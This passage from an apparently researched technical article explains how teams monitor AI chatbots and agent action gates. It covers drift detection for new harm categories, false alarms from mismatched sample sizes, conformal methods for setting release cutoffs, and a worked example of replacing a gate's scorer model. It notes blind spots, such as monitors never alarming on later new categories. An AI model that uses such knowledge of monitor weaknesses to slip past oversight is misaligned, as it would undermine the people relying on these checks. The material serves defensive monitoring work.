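The researchers tested this by mixing a new category of harm into a stream of chatbot exchanges, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%, about 7,300 items after the change began. Roughly 420 of those items were from the new category. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

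A monitor can also miss new kinds of bad traffic after earlier kinds have been added to its baseline. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another, and added each to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic once they had successfully retrained the probes. In two of the five sequences, the last category never triggered an alarm.

### False alarms from mismatched samples

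A monitor can report drift that isn't there if it compares samples of different sizes without allowing for the difference in size. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives an example from a simulated system for banks, which converts each record of an agent's reasoning to a list of 128 numbers and compares the average of 500 approved records with the average of the latest 100.

Splitting the 500 records into two halves and comparing them underestimates the difference to expect by chance between samples of 500 and 100. The random variation is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. This is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100, which is 50% more. A threshold set this way to flag 5% of unchanged agents flagged about 90% of them. Because the comparison combines 128 numbers, the difference due to chance varies little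 between comparisons, so a 50% increase puts nearly every agent over the threshold.

The remedy is to repeatedly draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved records, measure the difference between each pair, and set the threshold from those differences. With this threshold, the monitor in the simulation passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven changed ones. The simulated change was large, so the result is stronger evidence that the false alarms disappeared than that the monitor can detect small shifts.

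When a gate handles few actions in a week, its block rate can double by chance. Suppose a gate blocked 40 of 10,000 actions last quarter, and the team wants an alarm if the weekly rate doubles. In a week with 500 actions, the team would expect two blocks, so four would trigger the alarm. Even if the underlying rate hasn't changed, four or more blocks will occur in about 14% of such weeks.

### Updating the cutoff on a stream

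Some methods adjust the cutoff continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents one for specialised language models, such as a hospital's question-answering system. A program checks whether each answer is correct, and the method keeps the share of released answers that fail this check at or below a target α.

The method tests a list of candidate cutoffs, 15 in the experiments, and keeps a running total for each, starting at 1. After every answer, it updates the total for each cutoff that would have released that answer, multiplying it by 1 + λα if the answer passed the check and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it failed. The method chooses λ, which acts like the size of a bet, before the result is known.

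If a candidate's failure rate is exactly α, these multipliers average 1 and the total has no tendency to grow, and if the rate is higher, the total tends to shrink. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a total ever reaches 300 to at most 1 in 300, so the method can certify a candidate whose total gets that far. With 15 candidates, the chance of certifying any bad one is at most 5%. The gate uses the most permissive certified cutoff and releases nothing until there is one.

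With a 5% target and λ at 0.5, each pass multiplies the total by 1.025 and each failure by 0.525. A candidate needs 231 passes in a row to reach 300, and each failure cancels about 26 passes.

The method's failure rate never exceeded the target in 480 test streams built from eight question-answering benchmarks and several targets. It released 29% to 72% of answers at the one target per benchmark that the researchers highlight. Khosravi and Huo then arranged questions in 16 unfavourable orders to imitate sudden shifts. The method again stayed within its limit in all 160 streams, whereas a well-known alternative that only keeps the long-run average on target exceeded the limit in 135. But the new method released no answers in nine of the 16 orders, so the abstract is wrong to say that it avoids complete refusal in every test.

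The method would be hard to use for an agent's gate. It requires checking withheld answers as well as released ones, because a more permissive cutoff can be certified only from items that the current one holds back. If the gate gets no feedback on blocked actions, its cutoff can't become more permissive. Khosravi and Huo also assume that the check is always right, but no program can reliably decide whether a user authorised a deletion.

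The target would also have to be far lower than 5%, because a gate that blocks nothing can meet 5% when harm is rare. With a target of 0.1% and the same λ, a candidate needs about 11,400 passes in a row. Checking a random tenth of the actions keeps the guarantee but can make certification take ten times as long. The basic version also never withdraws a certificate, so it can miss a later decline. Another version restarts on a schedule, and after each restart it needs 100 to 400 rounds before it can release anything.

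### A worked update

For most teams, a planned comparison at each update is more practical. In this invented example, a team wants to replace the model behind its scorer, which blocks actions at a score of 80 out of 100.

The team first pins everything that affects a score: the model version, the prompt, the code that assembles the context, and the cutoff. Otherwise a provider could change the model during the comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved prompt and comparing it at every run with the hash of the prompt in use. They also recommend suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until it passes its tests again. A team can likewise suspend a scorer whose model has changed, and use the pinned version or human approval until the changed scorer passes its tests.

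Next, the new scorer runs alongside the old one on live traffic, but only the old one's scores determine which actions are blocked. Out of 50,000 actions, the new scorer would have blocked 500 that the old one allowed, and allowed 50 that the old one blocked. Reviewers can concentrate on these 550 disagreements. The 500 actions ran, so their results are on record, but the 50 did not and need closer study. The team also counts refusals and unreadable answers separately, because a gate that fails closed would block those actions. The trial can't show harmful actions that both scorers allow, or how the agent would react to the new blocks.

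The team then compares operating points on 20,000 stored acceptable actions and 300 labelled harmful ones.

| | Old scorer, cutoff 80 | New scorer, cutoff 80 | New scorer, cutoff 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 80 (0.4%) | 260 (1.3%) | 80 (0.4%) |
| Harmful actions blocked | 255 (85%) | 276 (92%) | 240 (80%) |

At the old cutoff, the new scorer seems better at catching harm, but it blocks three times as many acceptable actions. Resetting the cutoff to 88 brings the false-block rate back to its previous level, but the new scorer then catches less harm than the old one did.

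The team checks whether chance could explain the drop by counting the harmful actions that only one scorer caught. The old scorer alone caught 27, and the new one alone caught 12. If the two were equally good, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √39, or 6.2. The actual difference of 15 is 2.4 times that, so the new scorer is probably worse at this false-block rate.

The team had decided beforehand to accept a fall in detection of at most three points. Sandoval and Topcu used a similar rule for accepting retrained probes, while leaving the classifier itself unchanged. Their rule allowed detection to fall and false blocks to rise by up to five points each, and 79 of 100 repairs passed, with a median of 600 new labels. Five points would be far too loose for this gate's false blocks, which could rise from 0.4% to 5.4%. Sandoval and Topcu's detection measurements, based on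 300 labels, had a standard error of three to seven points, so some repairs may have passed or failed by chance.

Here detection fell by five percentage points, so the team rolls back to the old model, prompt and cutoff together. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can keep the cutoff at 88 and accept 15 more misses among the 300 harmful actions, or lower it to 85, where the new scorer catches 255 again but blocks 130 acceptable actions instead of 80.
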